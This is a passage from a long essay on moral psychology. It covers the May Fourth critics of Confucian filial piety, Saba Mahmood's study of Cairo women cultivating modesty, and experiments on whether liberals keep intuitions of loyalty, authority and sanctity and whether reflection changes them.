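Some Chinese writers who had grown up studying the classics later turned against filial piety, in what historians usually call the May Fourth movement, after the student protests of 4 May 1919. Wu Yu argued in 1917 that the Chinese family was the foundation of despotism, because sons who learned to submit to their fathers would also submit to rulers. The early Confucian Master You had made the same connection approvingly in *Analects* 1.2, where he says that people who are filial at home rarely like to oppose their superiors. The narrator of Lu Xun's story *Diary of a Madman* (1918) looks through a history book full of talk of virtue and finds the words "eat people" between the lines. Lu Xun also argued that parents do their children no favour by having them, so children owe no debt for it.

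These writers knew exactly what they were giving up, and they show that even a thorough Confucian education does not guarantee that someone will stay Confucian. But they were responding to China's decline as well as to better arguments. The country had been losing wars and territory for decades, and many of them blamed its weakness on its customs. They kept one binding value, loyalty to China, and used it as a reason to reject another.

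Some of them also did not live by their conclusions. Hu Shi wrote a poem telling his infant son to be an upright man and not a filial son. Yet both he and Lu Xun had married women their mothers chose for them. They may have been weak-willed or kept an intuition that their theory did not account for.

### The women's mosque movement in Cairo

Between 1995 and 1997 the anthropologist Saba Mahmood did fieldwork on a modern discipline of this kind in five Cairo mosques, where women met to teach each other scripture and practise the virtues it required. *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* (Mahmood 2006) describes four working women in their mid to late thirties. None came from a devout family, and some had struggled with their relatives to become devout.

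One of them, Amal, was confident and outspoken. She knew that God required shyness, or modesty, but thought it would be hypocritical to act shy when she didn't feel it. Then she read a verse in the Quran about a woman who approaches Moses shyly, and concluded that shyness was a good deed like any other and that she could create it in herself by practising. She said that in time it imprints itself on your inside. Her friend Nama compared this to wearing the veil. At first a woman is embarrassed because people tell her she looks old and will never find a husband, but later she feels uncomfortable without it.

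For these women, actions created feelings, whereas people usually assume that feelings come first and actions express them. Emory University's *Saba Mahmood* (2024) gives more examples: taking part in prayer creates the desire to pray, and weeping creates the fear of God. Mahmood traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that people become brave by doing brave things, and to the medieval Muslim theologian al-Ghazali.

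Amal is a real person whose wish to be better would make her more traditional under Yudkowsky's procedure. Learning where her modesty came from would not upset her, because she had cultivated it herself.

Some of Mahmood's readers complained that the women were blindly following patriarchal rules. In the *Preface to the 2012 Edition* of *Politics of Piety*, Mahmood (2012) replied that these critics ignore how much reasoning and commentary the women's training involved, and that they recognize only one kind of critical thought. She didn't claim that the training was good or that it promoted equality between the sexes. A hostile reviewer in the Middle East Quarterly complained that the book contains almost nothing about the women's personal circumstances. Those circumstances matter here because we would want to know what Amal would have lost by stopping. Mahmood also worked with women who were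 active in the movement, and people who had tried the discipline and given it up might have told her something different.

### Cultivation and indoctrination

Nama hoped to become uncomfortable without a veil, and she did. A critic would expect the same discomfort if the movement had conditioned her. Since the discomfort fits both descriptions, we have to look at how she developed it to judge which is right.

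When Mencius said that human nature is good, he meant that people tend to become good in a healthy environment, just as orange trees naturally bear fruit even though most orange seeds never sprout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this is circular if a healthy environment just means one that produces good people. It suggests that Mencius can avoid this with independent evidence, such as evidence that hungry and frightened people show less compassion. Criteria for good reflection need the same kind of independence. They shouldn't mention reverence or autonomy, and we should be willing to apply them to people we agree with.

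One such criterion is whether the person knows the alternatives. The Cairo women did, since their own families were not devout and they lived in a city where prominent secular writers praised modesty but denied that it required a veil. Xunzi also knew Mozi's arguments and answered them. A boy in a remote village who had heard of only one way to mourn would fail this criterion, though that alone wouldn't make his view wrong.

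Another question is whether a practitioner is free to leave, and here the Confucian record is bad. Under China's last imperial law code, a court could have a son strangled for cursing his parents if they brought the complaint. Until 1905, the main route to public office was an examination on the Confucian classics. When the state rewards reverence and kills people for insolence, widespread reverence is very weak evidence of what people would think after free reflection. The Cairo movement does much better. The Egyptian government distrusted it, monitored its lessons and sometimes suspended them, so the women had few official rewards for joining, though their friends might still have made it hard to leave.

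It also matters whether a person would keep the value after learning what caused it. Xunzi and Amal easily pass this test. It rules out values that depend on a hidden cause, such as when a young man thinks he reveres a guru for his wisdom but does so because the guru has been keeping him short of sleep. But thorough training could also produce a value that survives any discovery about its cause. A soldier trained to despise the enemy, for example, may be quite happy to learn how his instructors did it.

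The training should also leave her able to find a mistake in it later. There is some evidence that Confucian training does this, since it includes a duty to remonstrate and the May Fourth writers went on to condemn the schooling they had received. The evidence from Cairo is weaker. Nama gave God's command as her first reason for veiling, and Mahmood does not report what would have persuaded her that God had not commanded it.

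### Whether liberal education passes

Mahmood proposes that scholars study how people learn to value autonomy, and suspects that some of the methods rely less on reasoning than their admirers assume. A child at a liberal school practises giving her own opinion long before she can defend the value of having one. Teachers praise her for speaking up, and after some years she feels uncomfortable when told to defer. This closely resembles Nama's account of the veil.

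Liberal education does well on freedom to leave but less well on knowledge of alternatives. A graduate of a secular university can join a convent or a strict mosque, and the law will protect her, although she may lose friends. But students read about many traditions and seldom practise one, so a Confucian would say that they reflect without having studied. If Amal is right, someone who has only read about modesty doesn't yet know what it is like to have it.

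Learning what caused their values makes little difference to most liberals. A woman who learns that she values independence because her parents rewarded it will probably, and reasonably, go on valuing it. But then she can't dismiss a devout woman's modesty just because it came from training. It would take experiments and surveys to find out how much universities change students' values through argument and how much through the people students meet there.

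The most informative people are those who have lived both with and without reverence or filial duty, because they can compare the two from experience. They have moved in opposite directions. Lu Xun grew up with filial piety and rejected it, while Amal and her friends grew up in families that weren't devout and chose devotion.

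## The view that purity and loyalty change their objects and survive

The May Fourth writers who rejected filial piety kept their loyalty to China. Some psychologists and journalists think secular liberals have likewise kept more of their intuitions about loyalty, authority and sanctity than surveys suggest. They think liberals may still feel loyalty to a political movement, deference to scientific experts, and reverence for nature, food or their own bodies.

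A woman might be willing to clean her bathroom with an old flag, yet be appalled when hikers scratch their initials into a canyon wall, eat only organic food, refuse to cross a picket line, and think it shameful for a politician to contradict climate scientists. McArdle (2015), in *Do Conservatives and Liberals Think Differently About Morality?*, suggests that liberals may care about sanctity and authority, but that their culture encourages them not to admit it. The American Conservative's *The Secret Conservative Inside Liberals* takes up this idea and describes campus activists as punishing blasphemy against groups they regard as victims. Critics who accept this unfriendly description can't also complain that liberals have no sense of the sacred.

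### Telling persistence from resemblance

Each of this woman's attitudes could rest entirely on care or fairness. Rottman (2014), in *Breaking down biocentrism*, separates two reasons people value nature for its own sake. Some don't want to hurt creatures that can feel, while others think nature has a purity or sanctity that people shouldn't violate. The first reason extends care to more creatures, which Singer would welcome. Only the second applies a binding intuition to a new object. So if someone opposes an oil pipeline only because a leak would poison fish and people, her view isn't evidence that sanctity has survived, even if she calls the pipeline a desecration.

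*Hindering Harm and Preserving Purity* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2015) describes several signs of a purity concern. People who have one don't need a victim to think an act wrong. They judge even accidental violations harshly, whereas most people think manslaughter is much less bad than murder. A slight contamination can matter to them even when it does no significant harm, and they may want to protect a forest no matter what must be given up for it.

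We can use these signs to test the woman's feeling about the canyon. Suppose the hikers had carved a rock face that nobody will see again and where nothing lives. If she no longer minds, she was thinking of other visitors or wildlife. If she still minds, her objection doesn't rest on harm, though it might be about beauty, like hating to see a scratch on a fine old table. Her objection is closer to sanctity if she would refuse to allow the carving even in return for a large donation to conservation.

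Similar tests work for food, loyalty and authority. A vegetarian at a party learns that the last of the soup, which the host is about to throw away, contains a spoonful of beef stock. Eating it would harm no animal, so if she feels it would defile her, food has become a matter of purity for her. She might also refuse it just because a strict rule is easier to keep. A man who would leave his union as soon as another won better pay values it as a tool, but he is loyal to it if leaving would feel like betrayal. Someone who trusts climate scientists only because they have usually been right is following evidence. Respect for authority would mean thinking that a layman who contradicts them is out of line even when he is right.

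### Mountains, pipelines and old forests

The psychologist Jeremy Frimer has produced much of the evidence that liberals hold things sacred. In *Liberals Condemn Sacrilege Too* (2015), Frimer, Caitlin Tell and Haidt studied reactions to climbers who had fixed permanent bolts in Cerro Torre, a mountain in Patagonia. Liberals condemned the bolts on grounds of sanctity, according to Experimental Theology (2016). Bisharat (2012) describes a climbing party that added about three hours to its descent from the same mountain by prying out about 120 of the 450 bolts another climber had left there four decades earlier. But climbers who avoid such aids say they climb by "fair means", so some may object to bolts as cheating rather than defilement.

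*Sacralizing Liberals and Fair-Minded Conservatives* (Frimer, Tell and Motyl, 2017) reports four studies of how people justify their views on same-sex marriage and the Keystone XL oil pipeline. On marriage, liberals appealed mainly to fairness and conservatives to the sanctity of traditional marriage. On the pipeline, liberals appealed mainly to the sanctity of the Earth, while conservatives appealed to fairness, including fairness to corporations, and to the economy and foreign policy. Liberals also rated sanctity as more relevant to the pipeline than conservatives did, according to UIC Today's *Moralistic thinking on political left, right not so different*. But these stated reasons don't settle whether liberals value sanctity apart from preventing harm, because someone who calls a pipeline a desecration may only mean that it is very harmful. Asking the same people about a pipeline that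 could neither leak nor warm the climate would help distinguish the two.

Public argument about the environment relies much more on harm than on purity. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, had coders rate 51 campaign videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on each of the five foundations. Care scored highest in both (3.66 in the videos and 2.47 in the articles), and purity scored lowest (2.21 and 1.24). If McArdle is right, campaigners might feel that nature is sacred and still argue from harm because their readers find that more respectable. The simpler explanation is that most environmentalism is about harm.

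One series of experiments comes closer to removing harm from the question. Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, asked 98 people how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things, in matched pairs such as an old-growth forest and a new pine plantation, or a culturally sacred plot of land and a building plot. On a seven-point scale, participants gave destroying the old, rare or sacred things an average rating of 5.79, compared with 3.64 for their counterparts. The difference remained after Bastian and colleagues controlled for how much participants thought the thing itself would suffer and how much its loss would matter to other people. Singer imagined himself as a quarried mountain and found nothing there to protect, but these participants evidently thought that destroying a thing could be wrong even if it couldn't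 suffer. But the list also included an antique table and a collection of rare coins, so the study shows that people value some objects for their own sake, which is broader than holding them sacred.

Children can also learn to moralize a new object quickly. Rottman and Kelemen told seven-year-olds about odd actions on an alien planet, such as filling a forest with cotton balls. When the researchers called the actions unnatural or disgusting, the children soon judged them wrong. Adults may be harder to influence. Feinberg and Willer gave 308 people either a purity appeal to clean up a contaminated environment, an appeal to protect the environment from harm, or a history of neckties. The purity appeal largely closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes, apparently because it reached conservatives through a value they already had. But *Do Environmental Messages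 Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* reports a preregistered replication with 705 Americans, meaning that the predictions and methods were published before data collection. It tested separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity and found no evidence that any of them narrowed the political gap more than an ordinary environmental message did. If a sense of the sacred can move from a church to a forest, the change probably takes more than reading a paragraph, since even Amal, who wanted to become modest, needed long practice.

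A strong general concern with purity does not make someone an environmentalist. Rottman and colleagues cite evidence that people who score higher on purity tend to oppose measures against climate change, even after controlling for conservatism. But *Which Moral Foundations Predict Willingness to Make Lifestyle Changes* found that Americans who valued purity were somewhat more willing to change their own habits for the climate, also controlling for ideology. Both findings could be true, since a person who admires self-discipline might give up flying and still oppose a carbon tax. Religious people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same idea. Some Christians think God made the Earth for people to preserve as it is, while others think God gave it to them as a garden to exploit.

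### Food and the body

Food is a good test because people who eat organic food often say they do it for their health, which is a care-based reason. The revised questionnaire's item about natural medicines avoids this problem by describing the manufactured ones as chemically identical. Someone who believes that description and still prefers the natural version can't be worried about the ingredients. Her preference may still not be moral, and we could call it a purity judgment only if she also disapproved of people who chose the manufactured pill.

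*What is Moral Sanctity?* (Fasoli, Saunders and Andrade, 2018) argues that psychologists have looked for sanctity mostly in political or bizarre cases, and that liberals recognize it in everyday ones, such as contaminating one's body or losing self-control. But its idea of sanctity also includes harm between people, which makes sanctity harder to distinguish from care. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* gives examples showing that the language of purity is weak evidence of a concern with purity. People have used it about copyright infringement, and when Pete Buttigieg, a Democratic presidential candidate, accused a rival of imposing a "purity test", he was complaining about criticism of an expensive fundraiser.

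### Obeying liberal and conservative authorities

Frimer told Live Science that he was at a dinner in Cuba when he began to doubt that the left dislikes authority (*Liberals Don't Hate Authority After All*). He wanted to ask two Brazilian socialists why Che Guevara's picture still hung everywhere after 50 years. The friend translating refused, because merely asking would offend them.

Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer (2014) tested the idea in three studies, reported in *Political Conservatives' Affinity for Obedience to Authority Is Loyal, Not Blind*. The first two showed that the words "obedience" and "authority" make people think of conservative authorities, such as army officers, so a question about authority in general is partly a question about conservative authorities. In the third study, participants judged obedience to particular authorities. Conservatives approved of it more than liberals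 did when the authority was conservative, such as a commanding officer, and liberals approved of it more when the authority was liberal, such as an environmentalist. The two groups agreed about office managers and other neutral authorities. Frimer and colleagues conclude that liberals and conservatives don't differ over obedience itself.

Liberals and conservatives might both obey an office manager just to keep their jobs, so their agreement about managers doesn't show how much either group respects authority for its own sake. Some people also seem to lack that respect. Reason's *Liberals Are as 'Obedient' to Authority as Conservatives* mentions earlier research in which libertarians gave little importance to respect for authority. Unless libertarians defer to someone the researchers did not ask about, they are a better example than liberals of people who have no strong authority intuition.

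### Changing the group in the question

Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The effect of ideological identification on the endorsement of moral values*, tested all five moral foundations in two preregistered experiments with 958 Americans, to find out whether liberals and conservatives have different values or just favour different groups. In the first experiment, 542 people answered either the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire or a version that named liberals, conservatives or middle-class people in every item. In the second, 416 people judged short stories. In one story, a student calls her professor a fool, and the professor is liberal, conservative or of no stated politics, depending on the version.

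The table gives the change in a participant's score for each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a seven-point scale. A positive number means conservatives scored higher, and an asterisk marks results not reliably different from zero.

| Group named | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaire** | | | |
| None (original) | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Conservatives | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
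| Middle-class people | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Liberals | −0.10 | −0.06* | 0.05* |
| **Stories** | | | |
| None (original) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Conservatives | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Liberals | 0.04* | −0.05* | 0.13 |

Conservatives scored higher than liberals on all three binding foundations even when asked about middle-class people, which suggests that the two sides differ in more than which groups they favour. Frimer and colleagues' conclusion about obedience therefore probably doesn't extend to everything the authority scale measures. But a difference in values can't be the whole explanation, because naming liberals removed most of the gap and, on loyalty in the first experiment, reversed it. Voelkel and Brandt think that people have both moral values and group interests, and compromise when the two conflict.

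Sanctity changed least in the stories, where conservatives scored higher even when the story was about liberals. However, Voelkel and Brandt changed a person's political label without changing what was defiled, such as by replacing a church with a forest. Their experiments therefore provide good evidence about loyalty and authority but little evidence about whether people now treat different things as sacred.

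### Values or partisanship

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they reveal any moral value. A liberal who wants people to obey an environmentalist probably sees obedience as a way to reduce pollution. Frimer and colleagues observe that both sides call for rebellion when the other side is in charge. Occupy Wall Street protesters ignored police and court orders in the name of justice, and the conservative Tea Party movement also challenged authorities. On this reading, people praise obedience when it helps their side, which is ordinary partisanship or even hypocrisy.

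Partisanship can be a form of loyalty, though, since someone who defends her own side because it is hers is being loyal to it. Voelkel and Brandt mention that loyalty may influence all the other foundations, and in the second experiment it seems to have influenced even care. Conservatives and liberals each condemned hurting the feelings of someone on their own side more strongly than the other group did. If partisan bias showed that liberals don't really value authority, it would also show that neither side really values care.

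The sceptic has a stronger case about endorsement. Idealized reflection concerns what people would still endorse after noticing what they do. Suppose a man discovers that he excuses students who insult conservative professors but not those who insult liberal ones. He would probably be embarrassed, and could become either stricter or more lenient with everyone. But if someone tells him that he stays in his union out of loyalty, he may well agree and feel proud of it. Both attitudes would look the same on a questionnaire, but only the loyalty to the union is likely to survive his noticing it. If, as McArdle suggests, liberals are discouraged from admitting such feelings, the outcome is harder to predict, because a person who finally admits to one might embrace it or decide that it was a prejudice.

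### What a survey about flags and chastity would miss

If the woman's feeling about the canyon is a redirected sense of sanctity, she would still score low on a survey about flags and chastity. If her grandmother scored high, researchers would wrongly report a decline between the generations. But if the woman cares only about wildlife and other visitors, the decline is real, and her environmentalism is better evidence for Singer's expanding circle than for the survival of sanctity.

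If partisanship explains the answers, scores could change without anyone's values changing. If people started thinking of scientists instead of generals when they heard "authority", liberals would appear to have become more deferential. Voelkel and Brandt recommend asking about many groups with different politics, or about the group each participant likes least, because being loyal or fair to one's own side takes little virtue. Researchers could study sanctity in a similar way by asking the same person about an altar, a war grave, a redwood and a vegetarian's soup.

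Even that would only compare people at one point in time. None of these studies followed anyone whose reverence shifted from one object to another, such as from a flag to a forest, so liberals and conservatives may simply have grown up revering different things. To show that reflection redirects an intuition, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed their minds.

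A devout man might also deny that sanctity survives such a change. If his granddaughter stopped going to church and began to feel about a canyon as he feels about the altar, a psychologist who defines sanctity as a readiness to hold things sacred could say that she had kept it. The grandfather would say that she had lost it, because he values God and not the feeling of reverence.

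## What happens when people are made to think harder

Experiments come closer than surveys to showing how reflection affects a person's loyalty or reverence, because a psychologist can make some people think harder, or keep some too busy to think, and then give everyone the same questionnaire.

### Which side makes the effort

Haidt expects such experiments to show liberals suppressing their intuitions about loyalty, authority and sanctity. In a 2010 handbook chapter, he and Selin Kesebir argued that everyone has five kinds of moral intuition, and that liberals narrowed their morality during the Enlightenment by suppressing these three. Suppression takes effort, so a tired or distracted liberal should sound more like a conservative.

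The political psychologist John Jost thinks that everyone cares about harm and fairness, and that conservatives make an extra mental effort to build up loyalty, authority and sanctity because doing so satisfies other motives, such as a dislike of change. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, who include Jost, found that how strongly people endorsed these three values was associated with their needs for certainty and security. If Jost is right, conservatives should sound more like liberals when they are distracted.

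In *Warning Bell*, Graham, Englander and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of suppression in liberals. The title comes from an earlier interview with a liberal man who had just heard a story about two men having consensual sex. He said that a warning bell went off in his head and that he discarded it because it "makes me feel silly".

In the first of four studies, 842 visitors to a website filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and some gave both a gut reaction and a considered answer to each item. The two answers differed by about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Liberals said that even their gut reactions went against loyalty, authority and sanctity, so if they suppress these intuitions, most of them don't know they are doing it.

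The next two studies therefore measured students' reactions indirectly. In one, 279 students saw a word such as "traitor" or "sin" for a fraction of a second and then sorted an adjective as positive or negative. People sort negative adjectives faster after seeing a word they dislike. Liberals reacted as negatively as conservatives to "traitor", "revolt" and "sin". They also reacted as negatively to these words as to "hurt", "cruel" and "cheat". When asked, however, they had rated the binding words less harshly. In the other study, 106 students saw a photograph followed by a Chinese character, and said whether the character was more or less pleasant than average. Feelings about the photograph tend to affect the rating. Photographs that illustrated loyalty, authority and sanctity influenced liberals' ratings about as much as conservatives'.

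In the last study, electrodes recorded the brain activity of strongly liberal and conservative students as they read moral opinions one word at a time. Liberals mostly agreed with statements that, for example, the traditional duties of one's gender are outdated, yet these statements produced a signal in them associated with unpleasant things. Statements in favour of those duties produced the same signal, so it may show only that liberals find the subject upsetting.

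These experiments do not establish much about moral values. "Sin" and "traitor" are unpleasant words in English whatever one thinks of sin or treason, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. Using photographs partly answers that objection, but with 48 liberals and 33 conservatives, the study could easily have missed a real difference. People can also feel a flash of dislike for something without judging it wrong, as the answers from Haidt's Philadelphia students showed.

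The man with the warning bell is also a doubtful example of reflection. He explained that he had a "preconceived ideology" that sex is acceptable between people of any sex, and that the feeling conflicted with it. That may be a good principle, but he had it before he heard the story, and embarrassment seems to be part of why he suppressed the feeling. An old-fashioned man might suppress a flash of sympathy for a deserter in the same way.

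### Distracting people or hurrying them

The best-known evidence for Jost's side comes from Wright and Baril (2011), in *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions*. When they distracted people or tired them mentally, conservatives' scores on loyalty, authority and sanctity fell. Conservatives seemed to need mental effort to maintain these values.

Graham and colleagues report two failed attempts to reproduce this result, one with 153 people and one with 2,396. *Are we at all liberal at heart?* (Isler, Yilmaz and Doğruyol, 2020) then reported two preregistered experiments with 3,275 people in all, some of whom had to answer quickly. Time pressure made no difference to the scores. The researchers suspected that people might have ready-made answers to familiar survey items, so the second experiment added short stories that participants would not have seen before. Time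 pressure did not affect responses to the stories either, and a combined analysis found strong evidence against an effect.

Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. Yilmaz and Saribay (2017), in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*, point out that agreeing with any item on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire raises a person's score, and that people who are busy or tired tend to agree with whatever they read. They cite an experiment in which distraction raised scores on both care and authority, and slightly raised scores on the other three foundations. A distracted person who agrees with every item will look like a strong conservative, because strong conservatives endorse all five foundations.

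Other researchers have found that respect for hierarchy, at least, takes little effort. In a thesis, VanBerkel reports that bar patrons with more alcohol in their blood rated hierarchy as more important and equality as less important. People she asked to judge values superficially also rated hierarchy higher than people she asked to deliberate. The bar study is an imperfect comparison, since heavy drinkers may differ from light ones even when sober. But the finding points in the opposite direction to Wright and Baril's. If respecting hierarchy needs no effort, conservatives can't be liberals who make an effort to respect it.

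In a smaller study described by the psychology news site PsyPost, 124 adults responded to moral dilemmas, half of them while watching for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed liberals but not conservatives. This fits the idea that liberals' judgments take more effort, but slowing people down doesn't necessarily change their answers.

Danger seems to matter more than distraction. Yilmaz and Saribay cite surveys of two representative samples, taken six weeks before and a month after the London bombings of July 2005. Loyalty was stronger in the second sample and fairness weaker, especially among liberals. Yilmaz and Saribay suggest that fear pushes people towards intuitive thinking. But people whose country had just been attacked may also have had a new reason to value loyalty, so the change is weak evidence about how mental effort affects moral values.

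### Ten minutes of training

Distracting people tells us little about idealized reflection, but making them think *more* is closer to what it requires. In an early experiment that seemed to show binding values weakening, Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri put participants into either an abstract or a concrete frame of mind and then gave them a short version of the questionnaire. *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness* (Dolan, 2014) reports that those thinking abstractly scored higher on care and fairness and lower on the binding foundations, whatever their politics. Napier and Luguri concluded that care and fairness are the "gist" of morality.

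The study had no neutral group, so abstract thinking might have lowered the binding scores or concrete thinking might have raised them. Later preregistered studies in the United States and Turkey, with 694 participants in all, did not reproduce the result. Abstraction is also not obviously an improvement. Someone who thinks about fatherhood in general may feel less than someone who thinks about her own father, and it isn't clear which of them understands the matter better.

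Yilmaz and Saribay used a more direct method, built around the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much is the ball? Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. In the first experiment, 396 Turkish adults answered three such questions either before or after the moral questionnaire. In the second, 103 students at a university in Istanbul tried several similar problems, and half of them had ten minutes of computerized training, with an explanation of each mistake and a warning not to trust the first answer that came to mind.

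The table gives average scores on the questionnaire's six-point scale. The last column shows the difference in standard deviations.

| Experiment and values | Prompted to think | Comparison group | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problems first (396 adults)** | | | |
| Care and fairness | 3.94 | 3.70 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty, authority and sanctity | 3.31 | 3.29 | 0.02 |
| **Training (103 students)** | | | |
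| Care and fairness | 4.78 | 4.46 | 0.51 |
| Loyalty, authority and sanctity | 3.19 | 3.13 | 0.08 |

Yilmaz and Saribay had predicted that scores for loyalty, authority and sanctity would fall, but those scores didn't fall. People on the left and right reacted alike. A tendency to agree with whatever is asked can't explain the rise in care and fairness, because it would have raised the other three scores too.

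Judging by the size of the groups, the first experiment could have missed a fall in binding scores of nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, and the second a fall of almost a third, so a modest effect remains possible. The two experiments are also awkward to compare, because solving the problems without help was the treatment in the first and the control condition in the second.

Taken at face value, the results give some support to people who expect reflection to change the balance between values. If care becomes more important to a woman and loyalty matters to her as much as before, she will choose care more often when the two conflict. Yilmaz and Saribay similarly conclude that Sauer was partly right to look for political agreement in care and fairness. But they add that their findings don't make the binding foundations any less moral, and participants valued loyalty as much after the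 training as before it.

### Reflective people and binding values

People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test tend to hold weaker binding values, at least in some countries. Deppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives*, compared Americans' test scores with their opinions on moral and economic issues in four samples, one of them nationally representative. People with higher scores were more liberal on moral issues such as school prayer and gay marriage, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.33. Scores were reliably linked to economic opinions in only one sample.

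Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, asked participants whether acts would be wrong even if society accepted them. Some of the acts were harmful, such as fraud, and others broke a norm without that kind of harm. More reflective participants distinguished more sharply between the two, and reserved the judgment that an act would be wrong even if accepted for the harmful ones. They report that participants' politics, education and sensitivity to gut feelings did not fully explain the pattern. This is the best evidence in the correlational studies that reflective people reject some sanctity judgments rather than just giving them less weight.

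The correlation has several possible explanations. The obvious one is that careful thinkers notice that their revulsion has no reason behind it. Reynolds et al. (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, propose the converse, that less analytic thinkers more readily accept intuitions that hold groups together. The correlation may also arise because the test partly measures skill with numbers, which takes people into universities and professions where religious conservatives are scarce. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations* reports that, in two large samples, people with higher cognitive ability endorsed the foundations less strongly, and that verbal ability in particular was linked to lower purity scores. The article also suggests that people without strong moral intuitions may be drawn to intellectual work.

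The obvious explanation fits the pattern across countries less well. Yilmaz and Alper (2019), in *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism*, reanalysed data from 7,263 people in 30 societies. Overall, binding scores were about a tenth of a point lower for each extra correct answer on a three-question version of the test. But the link was concentrated in WEIRD countries, such as Sweden and the United States, and was negligible in the others, such as India, China, Turkey and Brazil.

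If careful thought exposed a mistake in sanctity, it should do so in India as well as in Sweden. But a clever young Swede who doubts a taboo can find a respected secular outlook that most of her friends may already share, while a clever young Indian can find equally sophisticated defences of reverence. On this reading, reflection helps people adopt the best-defended view around them, which depends on where they live. Alternatively, three translated arithmetic puzzles may measure reflectiveness less well outside the countries where psychologists developed them. However, Yilmaz and Saribay also found no link in their first experiment between Turkish participants' test scores and any of the five foundations, although the same kind of test had been enough to raise care and fairness.

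### Two minutes on incest

Unlike these experiments, *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) gave people an argument to think about. Participants read Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, and then either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had extra time to consider it. This is what we would expect if reflection responds to reasons, since neither extra time alone nor a weak argument led people to excuse the siblings.

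Larger studies did not reproduce this result. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave the same task to Czech students in two preregistered replications. In the first, with 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor two minutes' reflection made a difference. In the second, with 717 students, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for those who had time to think.

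In another experiment in the 2012 paper, people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after taking the Cognitive Reflection Test, which was meant to make them think more carefully. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures to reproduce the paper's results, and in one of them taking the test first did not make people's answers more utilitarian. Yilmaz and Saribay used the same method in their first experiment. They checked with 141 other people that it improved performance on a different reasoning task, but their training experiment is safer to rely on.

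*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) reports three experiments on moral dilemmas in which people thought about their reasons, thought about their intuitions, or simply responded. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms, such as a rule against killing, but their attention to consequences did not reliably change. Most such norms protect individuals, so the result isn't direct evidence about loyalty or sanctity. It does count against the assumption that reflection will eventually lead people to consider only who gets hurt.

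Thinking about consequences doesn't produce agreement either. In *Does Momentary Outcome‐Based Reflection Shape Bioethical Views?*, Isern‐Mas, Bystranowski and colleagues (2024) identified the factual questions on which seven divisive issues, including abortion, vaccines and genetically modified organisms, seem to depend. Participants gave their moral views, and a week later they thought about the factual questions and gave their views again. They did reason from consequences, but the average opinion did not become more liberal or move in any other direction, and people disagreed as much as before. Isern‐Mas and colleagues think this is because people have so much freedom in how they answer the factual questions.

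This failure is less damaging to idealized reflection than it looks. If one person thinks modified crops are poisonous and another thinks they are safe, they will reach opposite conclusions even when both reason from consequences, and full information would correct one of them. The experiment shows that reflection without new facts leaves people apart. Convergence under idealized reflection depends on how much people would still disagree once everyone had the facts, which the experiment did not measure.

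### A term of moral philosophy

A few minutes may be too short to change someone's mind about something important. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 students through an introductory ethics course at Princeton, and 62 students who were not taking it. At the start and end of the term, both groups judged how acceptable various actions were and reported how confident they were and how much they relied on intuition and on deliberation. The analysis covered 12 issues, from eating meat to the death penalty. The course presented arguments and thought experiments on both sides of most of them.

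The philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point further on a seven-point scale than the other students' views did. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides on an issue. Students were not randomly assigned to the course, but the two groups began with similar views and similar scores on measures such as open-mindedness.

Oktar and colleagues measured how far students' views moved, without predicting a direction. Two of the largest changes concerned eating meat and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. Students mostly agreed about these at the start of the term but were divided by the end. Since most people eat meat and buy things they don't need, the students presumably began by thinking both were acceptable and moved toward the views of Singer, whose essay on famine was on the reading list. Views on abortion barely changed.

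The list of issues includes little about loyalty, authority or sanctity. Immigration restrictions raise the question of what people owe their compatriots, and the course discussed euthanasia partly as a possible violation of human dignity, but no item concerned respect for the flag, obedience to parents or treatment of the dead. A student could become a vegetarian during the course and remain just as devout. The study is therefore good evidence that a term of argument can change moral views, but very weak evidence that it would lead people to discard loyalty, authority or sanctity as moral values.

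Students who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident in their views but were no more likely to change them. Students who came to rely less on intuition did change their views, and those who went from relying on it heavily to almost ignoring it changed the most. Argument seems to have worked mainly by making students doubt their first reactions.

That should worry a defender of sanctity, whose case often rests on reactions she can't put into words. But it doesn't show that the reactions were wrong. A student who learns to distrust intuition in general will give up a sound one as readily as a prejudice, and we can't tell from the study which she did. In a small test of this within the course, half of the students spent part of each week's discussion on how intuition can bias judgment, while the others discussed the week's material. This made almost no difference. Telling people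 that intuitions mislead may be much less effective than showing them a case in which two of their own conflict.

### Universities and deliberative polls

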